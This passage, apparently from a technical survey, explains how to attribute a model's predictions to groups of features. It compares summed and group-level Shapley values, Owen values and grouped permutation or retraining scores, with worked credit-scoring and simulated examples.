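Integrated gradients has the same problem. For the continuous function $\min(1, x_0 + x_1 + \dots + x_k)$, with every input at 1 and a baseline of zeros, the $k$ text columns together also get $k/(k+1)$. The method's invariance under linear re-encoding does not prevent this, because networks with different numbers of text columns give the same output at the baseline and at the input, but not along the line between them.

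### Late payments in two encodings

The late-payment example in *Why Groups Matter*, where re-encoding changes the summed Shapley value from about 1/2 to 2/3, is a small case of the same saturation. The three columns are payments less than three months late, payments later than that, and another feature. With the input (0, 20, 20) and a baseline of zeros, either of the last two columns alone can bring the output close to 1. The first column stays at zero and adds nothing, so the late payments have only one active column.

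When the lender replaces the first count with the total number of late payments, the input becomes (20, 20, 20). Any of the three columns is now enough, so the late payments have two active columns. Their shares of 1/2 and 2/3 match $k/(k+1)$ for $k = 1$ and $k = 2$. As one player, the late payments get about 1/2 in both encodings. (The paper prints the first input as (0, 40, 20), which does not match its re-encoded input of (20, 20, 20). The Shapley values are about the same with either number.)

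The sums differ because each encoding creates different mixtures of the applicant and the baseline. In the second encoding, setting only the total to zero produces an impossible applicant, with zero late payments overall but 20 that are more than three months late. Setting only the count of very late payments to zero turns 20 very late payments into 20 slightly late ones. Neither mixture occurs in the first encoding.

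When the group is one player, its columns either all come from the applicant or all come from the baseline. The group's value therefore stays the same under any invertible re-encoding, linear or non-linear, that preserves the model's predictions.

### Which properties each method satisfies

*Why Groups Matter* compares baseline Shapley values, integrated gradients and group-level Shapley values on six properties. The first two concern single features, and the other four concern groups.

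| Property | Shapley values, summed | Integrated gradients, summed | Group as one player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling or shifting a feature does not change its score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If a feature raises the prediction, increasing it never lowers its score | Yes | No | Yes |
| Linear re-encoding of a group does not change the group's score | No | Yes | Yes |
| Replacing a group's features with ratios does not change the group's score | No | No | Yes |
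| If a feature raises the prediction, increasing it never lowers its group's score | No | No | Yes |
| Moving a count from a less serious feature to a more serious one never lowers their group's score | No | No | Yes |

The last two properties hold for group-level values because each term in the formula compares the output with and without the group. If the applicant's record gets worse, the output with the group rises or stays the same, while the output without it does not change. Therefore no term can fall, and neither can their weighted average.

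The researchers give counterexamples for the other methods. In the first, the model is $\sigma(-10 + 10x_1 + 10x_2 - 10x_3)$, where $x_1$ could be the number of late payments, $x_2$ the amount owed and $x_3$ a credit score that lowers the risk. The applicant's $x_1$ rises from 2 to 4. In the second, the model is $\sigma(-10 + 5x_1 + 10x_2 - 10x_3)$, and three payments move from $x_1$, the less serious count, to $x_2$, the more serious one. The table gives the score of the group containing $x_1$ and $x_2$ before and after each change.

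| Change in the input | Shapley values, summed | Integrated gradients, summed | Group as one player |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2) to (4, 2, 2) | 1.33 to 1.17 | 2.00 to 1.50 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| (3, 3, 2) to (0, 6, 2) | 1.25 to 1.00 | 1.80 to 1.50 | 1.00 to 1.00 |

Scores can exceed 1 because $x_3$ has a negative score that offsets them. For integrated gradients, before any changes, the expression inside $\sigma$ rises by 20 from baseline to input, with +40 from the group and −20 from $x_3$. Since the output rises by almost exactly 1, the group scores 2 and $x_3$ scores −1. After the first change, the expression rises by 40, with +60 from the group and −20 from $x_3$. The score of $x_3$ becomes −0.5 and the group's score falls to 1.5, even though the applicant's record has become worse.

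The researchers call such a result absurd. It would be hard to explain to an applicant, but the predictions in both examples were within 0.0001 of 1 before the change, so they could hardly rise further. Only the division of credit between the group and $x_3$ changed.

The counterexample for ratios has a flaw. In it, the model $\sigma(-10 + 3x_1 + 4x_2 + 5x_3)$ predicts bankruptcy from total assets, retained earnings and sales, and the input is (5, 5, 5). Replacing retained earnings with their ratio to total assets lowers the group's integrated gradients from 0.58 to 0.49 and its summed Shapley values from 0.66 to 0.50. But the baseline is zero for every feature, so the ratio there is undefined (0/0).

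A baseline of (1, 0, 0) avoids the problem and supports the same conclusion. With this baseline, the group's integrated gradients fall from 0.56 to 0.46 between the two encodings, and its summed Shapley values fall from 0.66 to 0.51. Treated as one player, the group has a Shapley value of 0.50 in both encodings.

The researchers also tested the methods on a public credit-scoring dataset with ten features, using a neural additive model. Three of the features count payments that were 30 to 59 days late, 60 to 89 days late, and 90 or more days late. For one applicant, all the methods ranked these three features first as a group, but the group-level method gave them much more weight than either sum did. When one payment moved from the 30-day count to the 60-day count, both sums fell, but the group-level value did not.

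This evidence comes from a single applicant, and the details are uncertain. The applicant's 30-day count was five, although the researchers say they replaced counts above four with four. If they did so here, the model would have treated the change as an additional late payment, and the group's score still should not have fallen.

### When the two methods agree

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, proved that the summed and group-level values are equal under two conditions. Their proof is for conditional Shapley values. The first condition is that features in different groups do not interact, so the model is a sum of one function per group:

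$$f(x) = \sum_G f_G(x_G)$$

The second is that the groups are statistically independent of each other. Features within a group may interact and correlate freely. Both methods then give

$$\phi_G = f_G(x_G) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_G(X_G)\big]$$

Under these conditions, a group adds the same amount whichever other groups have already joined. The order therefore affects only how that amount is split among the group's components. Jullum and colleagues note that real models rarely meet both conditions. The two methods can also agree when the conditions do not hold.

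Au and colleagues worked out which interactions make the methods disagree. They write the payoff as a sum of effects of single components, pairs, triples and so on. A Shapley value divides each effect equally among the players involved. Suppose an effect involves two text components and age. The text gets 2/3 of the effect if its components are separate players, but 1/2 if the whole text is one player.

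More generally, let $\epsilon_S$ be the joint effect of a set $S$ of components, and let $g_S$ be the number of groups that $S$ touches. The difference between the methods is

$$\phi_G - \sum_{i \in G} \phi_i = \sum_{S} \epsilon_S \left(\frac{1}{g_S} - \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|}\right)$$

where the sum on the right covers every $S$ that includes at least one component of $G$. The bracket is zero for single components, for interactions within one group and for pairs from two different groups. Only interactions among three or more components, from at least two groups, can make a difference.

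In the re-encoded credit example, each column alone has an effect of about 1, each pair has an interaction of −1, and all three together have an interaction of +1. The late payments get 2/3 of the three-way interaction when treated as separate columns but 1/2 when treated as one player, which accounts for the whole gap of 1/6 between the two methods.

Au and colleagues call the difference a *remainder* and suggest using it to measure higher-order interactions between groups. A large remainder shows that such interactions exist, but a remainder of zero does not rule them out. Positive and negative interactions can cancel, and the bracket is zero for some higher-order interactions, such as one with two components from each of two groups.

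### Correlated groups

Conditional Shapley values can differ between the methods even if the network has no interactions. Suppose a network uses only age, and a second group consists of $k$ exact copies of age that the network ignores. Any one of the $k+1$ columns reveals the prediction, so the payoff behaves like the saturating network above. The copies together get $k/(k+1)$ of the credit if their values are added and 1/2 if they are treated as one player. Marginal Shapley values give the copies zero by either method, because changing them does not affect the output.

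Jullum and colleagues measured the effects of correlation and interaction in a simulation with ten normally distributed features. They set the correlation between features to 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9, and split the features into either three groups of 4, 4 and 2 or five pairs. For each setting, they compared the two methods at 100 test points, with the model's predictions scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

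For linear models, the gap between the methods grew with the correlation and was larger for the three groups than for the five pairs. Adding products of features from different groups did not by itself create a gap, which agrees with the formula above because each product involves only two features.

In another test, the researchers fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied only the correlation between groups. The gap stayed small when the correlation between groups was weak. With five pairs, it grew only when that correlation was strong. The choice of method therefore matters less when an analyst groups highly correlated features together.

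In the simulation, the gap was large for a non-linear model with terms of the form $ab + ab^2 + a^2b$, where $a$ and $b$ belong to different groups, even when all features were independent. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because each of these terms involves only two features, and both methods divide such a term in the same way when the features are independent. The gap may come from a mistake in the simulation or from estimation error, since the researchers approximated each expected output with 1,000 random draws.

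### The savings in computation

Putting $M$ features into $G$ groups reduces the number of combinations to evaluate by a factor of $2^{M-G}$. Jullum and colleagues give the example of 50 features in five groups, where the factor exceeds $10^{13}$. The loan network has 73 components in three groups, so grouping reduces about $9 \times 10^{21}$ combinations to eight. With a fixed baseline, eight predictions are enough to compute all three group values exactly.

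Adding up component values has no such advantage, because the analyst must first estimate all 73 of them. Even with grouping, an analyst who wants conditional values must still estimate how the missing groups depend on the known ones. The number of combinations also doubles with each additional group, so a model with 40 groups would still need about $10^{12}$ combinations.

Jullum and colleagues explained a random forest that predicts car-insurance claims, using a real dataset of 10,302 records. They grouped the features into personal information (13 listed features), driving record (four) and car (four). For one driver with a revoked licence and ten penalty points, the driving record substantially raised the predicted probability of a claim. For another, personal information lowered the prediction while the driving record raised it. Three signed scores are much easier to read than a separate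 score for every feature.

### One-hot columns

One-hot columns make an especially clear case for treating a group as one player, because the group's score can be checked against the Shapley value of the original category. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, showed that the columns' conditional Shapley values generally do not add up to the category's own value. Completeness fixes the total across all variables, so any error in the category's score also changes the scores of other variables. In their two-variable proof, treating the columns as one player gives the correct values for both the category and the other variable.

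They tested this with three continuous variables and one categorical variable that had three possible values. The model was linear in the continuous variables, but its coefficients depended on the category. For one observation, the categorical variable's summed score changed sign depending on the encoding. Over 1,000 new observations, the errors from adding up column values were large in almost every case, and much larger for dummy encoding, which drops one of the columns, than for one-hot encoding.

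The test measured error relative to the correct value, which exaggerates errors in values close to zero. It also does not show how often an error changes which variable ranks highest. In *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021) give a better idea of how often rankings change. They trained a random forest on census data to predict income from marital status, type of employer, race and education. Switching from summing the Shapley values of a variable's columns to treating those columns as one player changed the ranking for 10% of 5,000 people. For one person, education was important by the first method and unimportant by the second.

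*Marginal* Shapley values have the same problem, as *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* shows. The cause is easiest to see in a network with two region columns, north and south, and a column $p$ that is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment. Its output is

$$f = p \cdot \max(\text{north}, \text{south})$$

Every real applicant has exactly one region, so the output always equals $p$ and region has no effect. For a northern applicant who has missed a payment, with a southern applicant who has not as the baseline, treating region as one player gives region 0 and the missed payment 1. Treating each column as a separate player gives north 1/3 and south −1/6, so region gets 1/6 in total and the missed payment gets 5/6.

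The extra credit for region comes from orders in which the south column changes from 1 to 0 before the north column changes from 0 to 1. In between, the applicant has no region and the network outputs 0. No real applicant could produce that output, but it affects the summed score. When region is one player, both columns change together, so the applicant always has a region.

A network with several categorical inputs needs all of them grouped at once. The formula that Amoukou and colleagues use merges the columns of one variable and leaves every other column as a separate player. Suppose the loan network's 73 columns were all active and any one of them were enough for an output of 1. Merging only the region columns would give region a score of 1/66, and merging only the text columns would give the text 1/10. With nothing merged, age would get 1/73. These scores add up to 0.13 instead of 1.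 If all groups were merged at once, each of the three inputs would get 1/3.

### Dividing a group's value among its components

An analyst may want to know which components contributed to a group's score as well as the score itself. The *Owen value*, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, provides both. It averages a component's marginal contributions only over orders in which the members of each group join one after another. For a component $i$ in group $G$, the formula is

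$$\mathrm{Ow}_i = \sum_{T}\sum_{K \subseteq G \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\;\frac{|K|!\,(|G|-|K|-1)!}{|G|!}\,\big[v(T \cup K \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup K)\big]$$

Here $T$ is a set of other groups that have already joined in full, and $K$ contains the members of $G$ that joined before $i$. The first fraction is the Shapley weight between groups and the second is the Shapley weight within the group.

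The Owen values in a group always add up to the group's value as one player. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* uses this fact to correct the usual practice of adding up the Shapley values of one-hot columns. The category's marginal Shapley value is instead the sum of its columns' Owen values. In the example with two regions, the Owen values are 1/4 for north and −1/4 for south, which correctly add up to zero. Only this total is meaningful, because the separate values still reflect the impossible applicant with no region.

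For the re-encoded late payments, the Owen values are about 1/4 for each of the two late-payment columns and 1/2 for the third feature. The ordinary Shapley values are about 1/3 for all three. The three columns have the same effect on the prediction, but the third feature gets twice the Owen value of each of the others because it is alone in its group. This violates symmetry. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to Shapley values and related measures, lists symmetry as the only classical property that the Owen value lacks. The Owen value satisfies the other three, which are completeness, zero credit for components that never change the payoff, and scores that do not depend on the components' names.

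Owen values are harder to compute than group totals. In the loan network, computing the exact Owen value of a region column requires 4 × 128 = 512 comparisons, but a text component requires about $3.7 \times 10^{19}$, so software still has to approximate its value.

The *two-step Shapley value* also divides a group's total among its components. It computes Shapley values within the group as if no other group existed, then adjusts every component's value by the same amount so that they add up to the group's value as one player. A component that the network ignores can therefore receive a nonzero score. In the first saturating network, suppose the text had 64 columns and the network ignored one of them. The group's value alone is 1 and its value as one player is 1/2, so each column loses 1/128. The ignored column would score −1/128, while its Owen value would be zero.

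### Letting larger groups count for more

Treating groups as equal players removes the effect of size, but an analyst may think that a group of 64 separate measurements deserves more weight than a single number. *Weighted Shapley values* allow this. They divide each joint effect in proportion to weights that the analyst assigns to the players, instead of equally. If $w_G$ is the weight of group $G$ and $\epsilon_T$ is the joint effect of a set $T$ of groups, then

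$$\phi_G^{w} = \sum_{T \ni G} \epsilon_T\,\frac{w_G}{\sum_{H \in T} w_H}$$

Effects that involve only one group go entirely to that group, so the weights matter only when groups interact. Without interactions, a group of 64 columns gets no advantage from its weight.

Weights equal to group size can raise or lower the larger group's Shapley value. If the network outputs 1 only when both age and text are present, neither has an effect alone and their joint effect is +1. With weights of 1 for age and 64 for text, the text receives 64/65, or about 0.98. If the network outputs 1 when either input is present, each has an effect of 1 alone and their joint effect is −1. The text then receives $1 - 64/65$, or about 0.02, because it also receives most of the negative joint effect.

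Size weights therefore do not reproduce the summed component values. In the saturating network, where any column is enough, the text gets 0.02 under size weights, compared with 0.98 from the sum. An analyst who wants larger groups to get more credit for redundant information would have to reverse the weighting, for example by making large groups more likely to join first. Any choice of weights also needs a justification other than the number of columns, or the results will again depend on the encoding, as they did before grouping.

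### The ranking depends on how the analyst draws the groups

One drawback of treating every group equally is that the scores depend on how the inputs are divided into groups. Suppose a network outputs 1 if either age or text is active and adds another 0.1 if age is active. With both active, age gets 0.60 and the text gets 0.50, so age ranks first. Suppose we then split the text into two groups, the purpose of the loan and the description of the applicant's job, either of which is enough for an output of 1.

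| | Text as one group | Text as two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Loan purpose | | 0.33 |
| Job description | | 0.33 |
| Text in total | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The network and its prediction have not changed, but the text as a whole now ranks above age. If the analyst split the text into $r$ such groups, its total would be $r/(r+1)$, which grows with the number of groups just as it previously grew with the number of columns. Merging groups has the opposite effect, so a lender could make two inputs look less important by reporting them as one.

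Adding up component values does not avoid this problem, because it treats every component as its own group, so whoever designed the encoding sets the group boundaries. In the loan network, an engineer may have chosen 64 text components for speed or accuracy, whereas age, region and text correspond to three questions on the application form.

Splitting a group changes another group's score only through interactions between that other group and at least two of the pieces. If the loan purpose and the job description each contributed separately to the output, splitting the text would leave age's score unchanged. Analysts can check how much the scores depend on the group boundaries by computing them under more than one reasonable grouping, as Jullum and colleagues recommend.

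Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different groupings, because each grouping defines a different game. They advise grouping features only if people would interpret or remove them together, not just because software can combine them. *Why Groups Matter* gives more specific rules for finance. Features belong together if they describe the same characteristic in the same units and a lender could reasonably record them in another form, so the number of late payments and annual income don't belong together under this rule. Features that an analyst combines into a ratio should also be in the same group.

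A second level of grouping can keep the loan purpose and the job description separate without giving the text more influence. An analyst can apply the Owen value to groups instead of components, treating these two as players inside a larger text group. In the example above, each would get 0.25 and age would keep its 0.60. Naudot and colleagues define this nested version. The analyst still has to choose the top-level groups.

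A high group score also doesn't show whether several components are strong individually or have a strong effect only together. Naudot and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fraud detector in which a location mismatch, a foreign internet address and VPN use all describe a suspicious login. Treating these signals as one player gives their total contribution, while Owen values show how much comes from each.

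They also describe the *Υ-value*, which assigns credit to the number of components present instead of to particular components. It is the average change in output when the number of known components rises from $c-1$ to $c$. If any active column is enough for an output of 1, all the credit goes to $c = 1$. If the network needs every column, all the credit goes to the largest $c$. With 64 text columns, the text's summed Shapley values are 0.98 and its group-level value is 1/2 in both networks, so neither score distinguishes the two.

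## Permuting, removing or retraining without a whole group

Shapley values average a group's contribution over many combinations of the other groups. Simpler scores use one combination, with either all or none of the other groups present. They measure how much a model's error changes after removing or adding a whole group's information, so there are no component scores to add up.

### Four scores for a whole group

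Au and colleagues define two scores computed by shuffling data and two computed by retraining the model. Let $\tilde X$ be another row drawn at random, and let $X_G$ be the group's columns and $X_{-G}$ all the others.

*Grouped permutation* measures the increase in error when each applicant receives another applicant's values for the whole group. Gregorutti and colleagues divide this score by the group's size.

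*Group-only permutation* shuffles everything except the group. It measures how much lower the error is than when the analyst shuffles all the inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(\tilde X), Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(X_G, \tilde X_{-G}), Y)\big]$$

*Leave-one-group-out* trains a new model, $f^{(-G)}$, without the group and compares its error with the full model's:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(f^{(-G)}(X_{-G}), Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(X), Y)\big]$$

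*Leave-one-group-in* trains a model, $f^{(G)}$, on the group alone and compares it with a model $f_0$ that always predicts the average outcome or the most common class:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_0, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(f^{(G)}(X_G), Y)\big]$$

| Score | Disturbed | Compared with | Retrained? | Question for the loan network's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped permutation | The group | The intact model | No | How much does this network rely on the text, given age and region? |
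| Group-only permutation | All other groups | The model with everything shuffled | No | How much can this network predict from the text alone? |
| Leave-one-group-out | The group, before training | The full model | Yes | Could the lender stop collecting texts without losing accuracy? |
| Leave-one-group-in | All other groups, before training | A constant guess | Yes | How well could the lender predict from texts alone? |

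The lender cannot use shuffling to decide whether to stop collecting texts, because a retrained network might recover the lost information from other inputs. Retraining takes more computation, but it requires only one new model per group (or one per group and data split with cross-validation). For the loan network, the lender would train three new models instead of 73.

In *From Counting Stations to City-Wide Estimates*, Kaiser, Klein and Kaack (2024) used grouped permutation to help cities decide which data to obtain. They predicted daily bicycle traffic in Berlin with gradient-boosted decision trees, using 184 features in eight groups. The 91 features from a cycling app ranked first, but the five calendar features ranked second, ahead of the 31 infrastructure features. The results show which sources the trained model relied on. To find out which source it can do without, a city would need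 the leave-one-group-out score.

Analysts can also use shuffling to choose which models are worth retraining. *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest looks for features to remove from its recommender systems. Pinterest disturbs whole sets of weak features in the existing model, retrains without the sets that are most promising to remove, then tests the new models on users. For a search model, sets of 32, 48 and 59 features all appeared safe to remove, both before and after retraining. But the test on users ruled out removing all 59, and Pinterest chose the set of 48, which was 43.2% of the model's features.

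### Why a group's columns must move together

If an analyst shuffled the loan network's eight region columns separately, and the regions were equally common, only 39% of applicants would still have exactly one region. The rest would have none or several, and the score would partly measure how the network responds to impossible applicants.

Separate shuffling can also exaggerate the importance of a group whose columns nearly cancel. Suppose the outcome is $x_1 - x_2$ plus noise, the model has learned this exactly, and the two columns have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. Their difference is small, so shuffling them together raises the squared error by only 0.04. Shuffling them separately raises it by 2.02, because the shuffled columns often differ widely.

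Scoring the columns one at a time and adding the scores can have the opposite effect. If a network averages 64 identical columns, shuffling one of them barely changes the prediction because the other 63 still carry the information. The 64 scores add up to 1/64 of the score for shuffling the whole group. As Arun and colleagues note, disturbing correlated features together measures the model's reliance on their combined signal.

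### Two groups with almost the same information

Whole groups can also stand in for each other. Au and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations with three groups of ten features. The first group contained noisy copies of a hidden variable $U$, and the second contained near-exact copies of the first group's features. The third group contained noisy copies of an independent variable $V$. Both hidden variables had variance 1, and the outcome was

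$$Y = 2U + V + \varepsilon$$

where the noise had little effect. The researchers trained a support vector machine and averaged the scores over ten data splits.

| Group | Grouped permutation | Group-only permutation | Leave-one-group-out | Leave-one-group-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.64 | 6.04 | −0.01 | 3.93 |
| Second, near-copy of the first | 2.57 | 5.90 | 0.00 | 3.93 |
| Third, independent | 1.75 | 1.76 | 1.01 | 0.58 |

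Most of these numbers fit a simple model in which the machine takes half of its information about $U$ from each of the first two groups, so that its prediction is $U + U + V$. In this model, shuffling any one group raises the squared error by 2, twice the variance of its term. The third group therefore ties with the other two under grouped permutation, although $2U$ has four times the variance of $V$. The measured scores for the first two groups are somewhat higher than 2, perhaps because both groups always carried the same value of $U$ in the training data.

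Under the same assumption, group-only permutation should give 6, 6 and 2, which is close to the reported scores. Leave-one-group-in should give about 4, 4 and 1. The third group's reported 0.58 is compatible with 1, since its standard deviation across splits was 1.01.

The leave-one-group-out scores are near zero for the first two groups because a new model can learn $2U$ from whichever group remains. An analyst who removed both groups because of these scores would raise the squared error by about 4. The scores are correct, but each applies only while the other group stays in the data. The same would happen if a lender supplied two embeddings of the same application.

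Au and colleagues propose a procedure for finding a small set of groups that work well together. It starts with the group that predicts best alone, then repeatedly adds whichever group improves the retrained model most, until the improvement falls below a threshold. In 100 random splits of the simulated data, it started with the first group 46 times and the second 54 times, then always added the third. The squared error fell from about 1.2 to 0.2. The first two groups were near-copies of each other, and adding the remaining one passed the threshold in only 15 splits, even though the threshold was just 0.001.

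The researchers also applied it to smartphone data, predicting people's conscientiousness from five groups of behaviour. App usage was chosen first in 82 of 100 splits. Music listening had a negative score on its own, but in nine splits it improved a model that already contained app usage and overall phone usage. Neither leave-one-group-out nor leave-one-group-in directly shows which combination to keep.

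### Equal group sizes, unequal redundancy

Correlation between groups explains the previous results, but correlation *within* groups affects the scores too. The simulation in which Au and colleagues varied these internal correlations used four independent groups of ten features. The first three groups affected the outcome through the same formula:

$$Z = 3X_3^2 - 4X_5 - 6X_7 + 5X_9\,d$$

Here $d$ is 0 or 1, depending on $X_8$. The fourth group had no effect. When all the groups had internal correlations of about 0.9, every method gave the first three groups equal scores and the fourth a score near zero.

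The researchers then reduced the correlations in the second and third groups. Their procedure gave correlations of about 0.87 between features in the first group, 0.64 in the second and 0.33 in the third. The scores now fell from the first group to the third, and under permutation with a random forest they fell by more than half. Retraining reduced the difference but did not remove it.

Part of the difference would appear even with a perfect model, because the groups did not have quite equal influence even though their formulas were equal. When $X_5$ and $X_7$ rise together, the terms $-4X_5$ and $-6X_7$ reinforce each other, so $Z$ varies more. Allowing for the other terms, the third group's $Z$ has roughly a fifth less variance than the first group's, and grouped permutation measures that variance.

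The rest of the difference probably comes from what the models learned. In the random forest, every feature in the first group, including those not in the formula, was more likely to be chosen for a tree's first split than any feature in the other groups. A forest can get roughly the same signal from any of ten highly correlated columns, whereas in the third group it has to find the few columns that matter.

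For groups of equal size, a higher score can therefore reflect greater redundancy. A sensor that records almost the same reading ten times may outrank one with ten distinct readings, even if both affect the outcome through the same formula. Au and colleagues consider the permutation scores less of a problem when the groups have similar internal correlations.

### Switching off branches of a neural network

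Some neural networks process each group in a separate branch before combining them, which allows an analyst to switch off a group inside the network. Jenul, Schrunner and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Feature-Block Importance in Artificial Multiblock Neural Networks*, compared three strategies for such networks:

- The *composite* strategy scores single features and takes the mean or maximum within each group. The feature scores come from VarGrad, which adds small random changes to the input and measures how much the gradient varies.
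- The *knock-in* strategy keeps one group's activations where the branches join and replaces all the others with their averages over the training data. A group scores highly if the resulting output still shares much information with the original output.
- The *knock-out* strategy replaces only the group's own activations with their averages. A group scores highly if the output loses much of its information.

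Knock-in resembles group-only permutation and knock-out resembles grouped permutation, but both compare the network's outputs with each other instead of with the true outcome. They can therefore show that a network relies on a group, but not whether that reliance improves its predictions. Neither strategy requires retraining.

Their measure is mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are independent and larger when one reveals more about the other. If $Y^F$ is the full output and the outputs are sorted into $\ell$ equal-width bins, the scores are

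$$\text{knock-in} = \frac{\mathrm{MI}(Y^F, Y^{(G)})}{\log_2 \ell}, \qquad \text{knock-out} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MI}(Y^F, Y^{(-G)})}{\log_2 \ell}$$

where $Y^{(G)}$ is the output with only group $G$ active and $Y^{(-G)}$ the output with only $G$ switched off. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, but an ignored group does not necessarily get a knock-out score of 0. The mutual information reaches $\log_2 \ell$ only if the outputs fill all the bins evenly. With normally distributed outputs and 16 bins covering eight standard deviations, a group that the network ignores would score about 0.24. This does not change the ranking, because the offset is the same for every group.

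Jenul and colleagues tested the strategies on 256 simulated features in eight groups of 32. The outcome depended on squares of the useful features, and in half of the tests also on their products. The researchers varied the strength of the useful features, their number, or both in opposite directions from group to group. They trained 30 networks per test and kept 18 to 20 after excluding poor fits and outliers. The table gives the average rank correlation between each strategy's ranking and its reference ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

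| Strategy | Strength varies | Number varies | Both vary | Strength varies, with products | Number varies, with products | Both vary, with products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, mean | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | −0.40 |
| Composite, maximum | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Knock-in | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Knock-out | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

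Each strategy had its own reference ranking, so these figures show whether each one measured what it was meant to measure, not whether the strategies agreed. The maximum did poorly when only the number of useful features varied, because seven of the eight groups had equally strong best features and were therefore tied in its reference ranking.

The mean failed in the last test. One group had a single useful feature with a coefficient of 7. Another had seven useful features and their 21 pairwise products, each with a coefficient of 1. The second group's coefficients add up to 28, four times the first group's total, but the average VarGrad scores tended to be higher for groups with a few strong features.

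All the simulated groups had the same size, so this experiment cannot show which strategy handles unequal sizes best. Servo, one of the two real datasets, is a small test of this, with 167 rows and four inputs. Two of the inputs are categories with four one-hot columns each, and the other two are single numbers. All the strategies ranked one of the single numbers first. The composite scores separated the inputs into only two levels of importance, compared with three for knock-in and four for knock-out.

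The other dataset describes 569 breast tumours using three groups of ten features: the averages, standard deviations and extreme values of the same measurements. Every strategy ranked the extreme values first, but only knock-in distinguished between the other two groups. According to earlier research, the averages overlap with the extreme values, while the standard deviations contain little information. Switching off the averages therefore makes predictions only slightly worse, because the extreme values can replace them, but the averages still predict well on their own. Leave-one-group-out and leave-one-group-in differed in the same way in the duplicate simulation, but here the network was not retrained.

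### How group size still matters

None of these scores adds up components, but large groups can still behave differently from small ones. When an analyst retrains a model, every useless column gives it more room to overfit. For ordinary linear regression with $p$ independent, normally distributed columns and $n$ training rows, the expected squared error on new data is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n - p - 1}\right)$$

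where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Suppose a model has nine other columns and 1,000 training rows. A useless group of 64 columns would then get an expected leave-one-group-out score of about $-0.07\sigma^2$, and one of 768 columns would get about $-3.5\sigma^2$. A network with good safeguards against overfitting would lose less. Unlike a sum of absolute attributions, which rises with useless columns, this score falls.

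Negative scores also occur in real data. Au and colleagues trained random forests to predict the heat value of 129 fuel samples from two light spectra and a humidity reading. Their scores are differences in mean squared error.

| Group | Size | Grouped permutation | Group-only permutation | Leave-one-group-out | Leave-one-group-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared spectrum | 231 | 30.51 | 42.20 | 8.34 | 27.35 |
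| Ultraviolet-visible spectrum | 134 | 2.85 | 14.38 | −2.14 | 15.74 |
| Humidity | 1 | 0.01 | 1.26 | 0.14 | −12.17 |

Both permutation scores rank the groups in order of size, but leave-one-group-in also favours the two spectra, so they seem to contain more information than humidity does. Humidity has the lowest score of all because a forest trained on that single column did worse than guessing the average, evidently because it overfitted the 129 samples. Leave-one-group-out ranks the ultraviolet-visible spectrum last, despite its 134 columns, because the forest was more accurate without it.

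Grouped permutation does not always rank large groups first. In the data on adolescents' depressive symptoms, its ranking of the nine groups has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from Bosschieter and colleagues' own score. It also puts the large group of brain-scan features seventh, but it puts personality first, ahead of life events and trauma.

Shuffling a large group can also create less realistic inputs than shuffling a small one. Suppose a group has $k$ independent columns, each with a correlation of 0.5 with a different column outside the group. A row's squared distance from the average row, adjusted for correlations, is a common measure of how unusual the row is. For normally distributed data, shuffling the group raises this measure by an average of $\sqrt{k}/3$ times its standard deviation before shuffling. The increase is 0.3 standard deviations for one column, 2.7 for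 64 and 9.2 for 768.

The model's behaviour on such inputs may have little to do with how it treats real applicants. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved a bound that shows why this matters. Let $f$ and $f'$ be two models whose predictions never exceed $B$ in size, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between their predictions on realistic inputs. If a share $Q$ of the filled-in inputs is realistic, their average predictions after some inputs have been replaced can differ by at most

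$$\delta Q + 2B(1 - Q)$$

If $Q = 1$, models that agree on all realistic inputs must also agree after the replacement. But the bound allows almost any difference when $Q$ is small, so two loan networks that make identical predictions for every real applicant could have different group scores.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) compared ordinary permutation with restricted versions that avoid unrealistic inputs, and found that unrealistic inputs had little effect on the scores of a neural network and a random forest. But it scored single features, and permuting an embedding of several hundred numbers could move the input much further from the training data.

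### Replacing a group with plausible values

*Conditional permutation* avoids most of the unrealistic inputs that ordinary permutation creates, because it changes only the part of a group that the other inputs cannot predict. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) developed a version for single features. *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* (Chamma, Thirion and Engemann, 2023) extended it to groups.

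One of their methods trains a random forest to predict the group's columns from the other groups. It then shuffles the prediction errors between rows and adds them back to the predictions:

$$\tilde X_G = \mathbb{E}[X_G \mid X_{-G}] + \text{shuffled}\big(X_G - \mathbb{E}[X_G \mid X_{-G}]\big)$$

The group's score is the increase in the network's error when it receives $\tilde X_G$. In the loan network, an older applicant would get a different text that an older applicant could plausibly have written.

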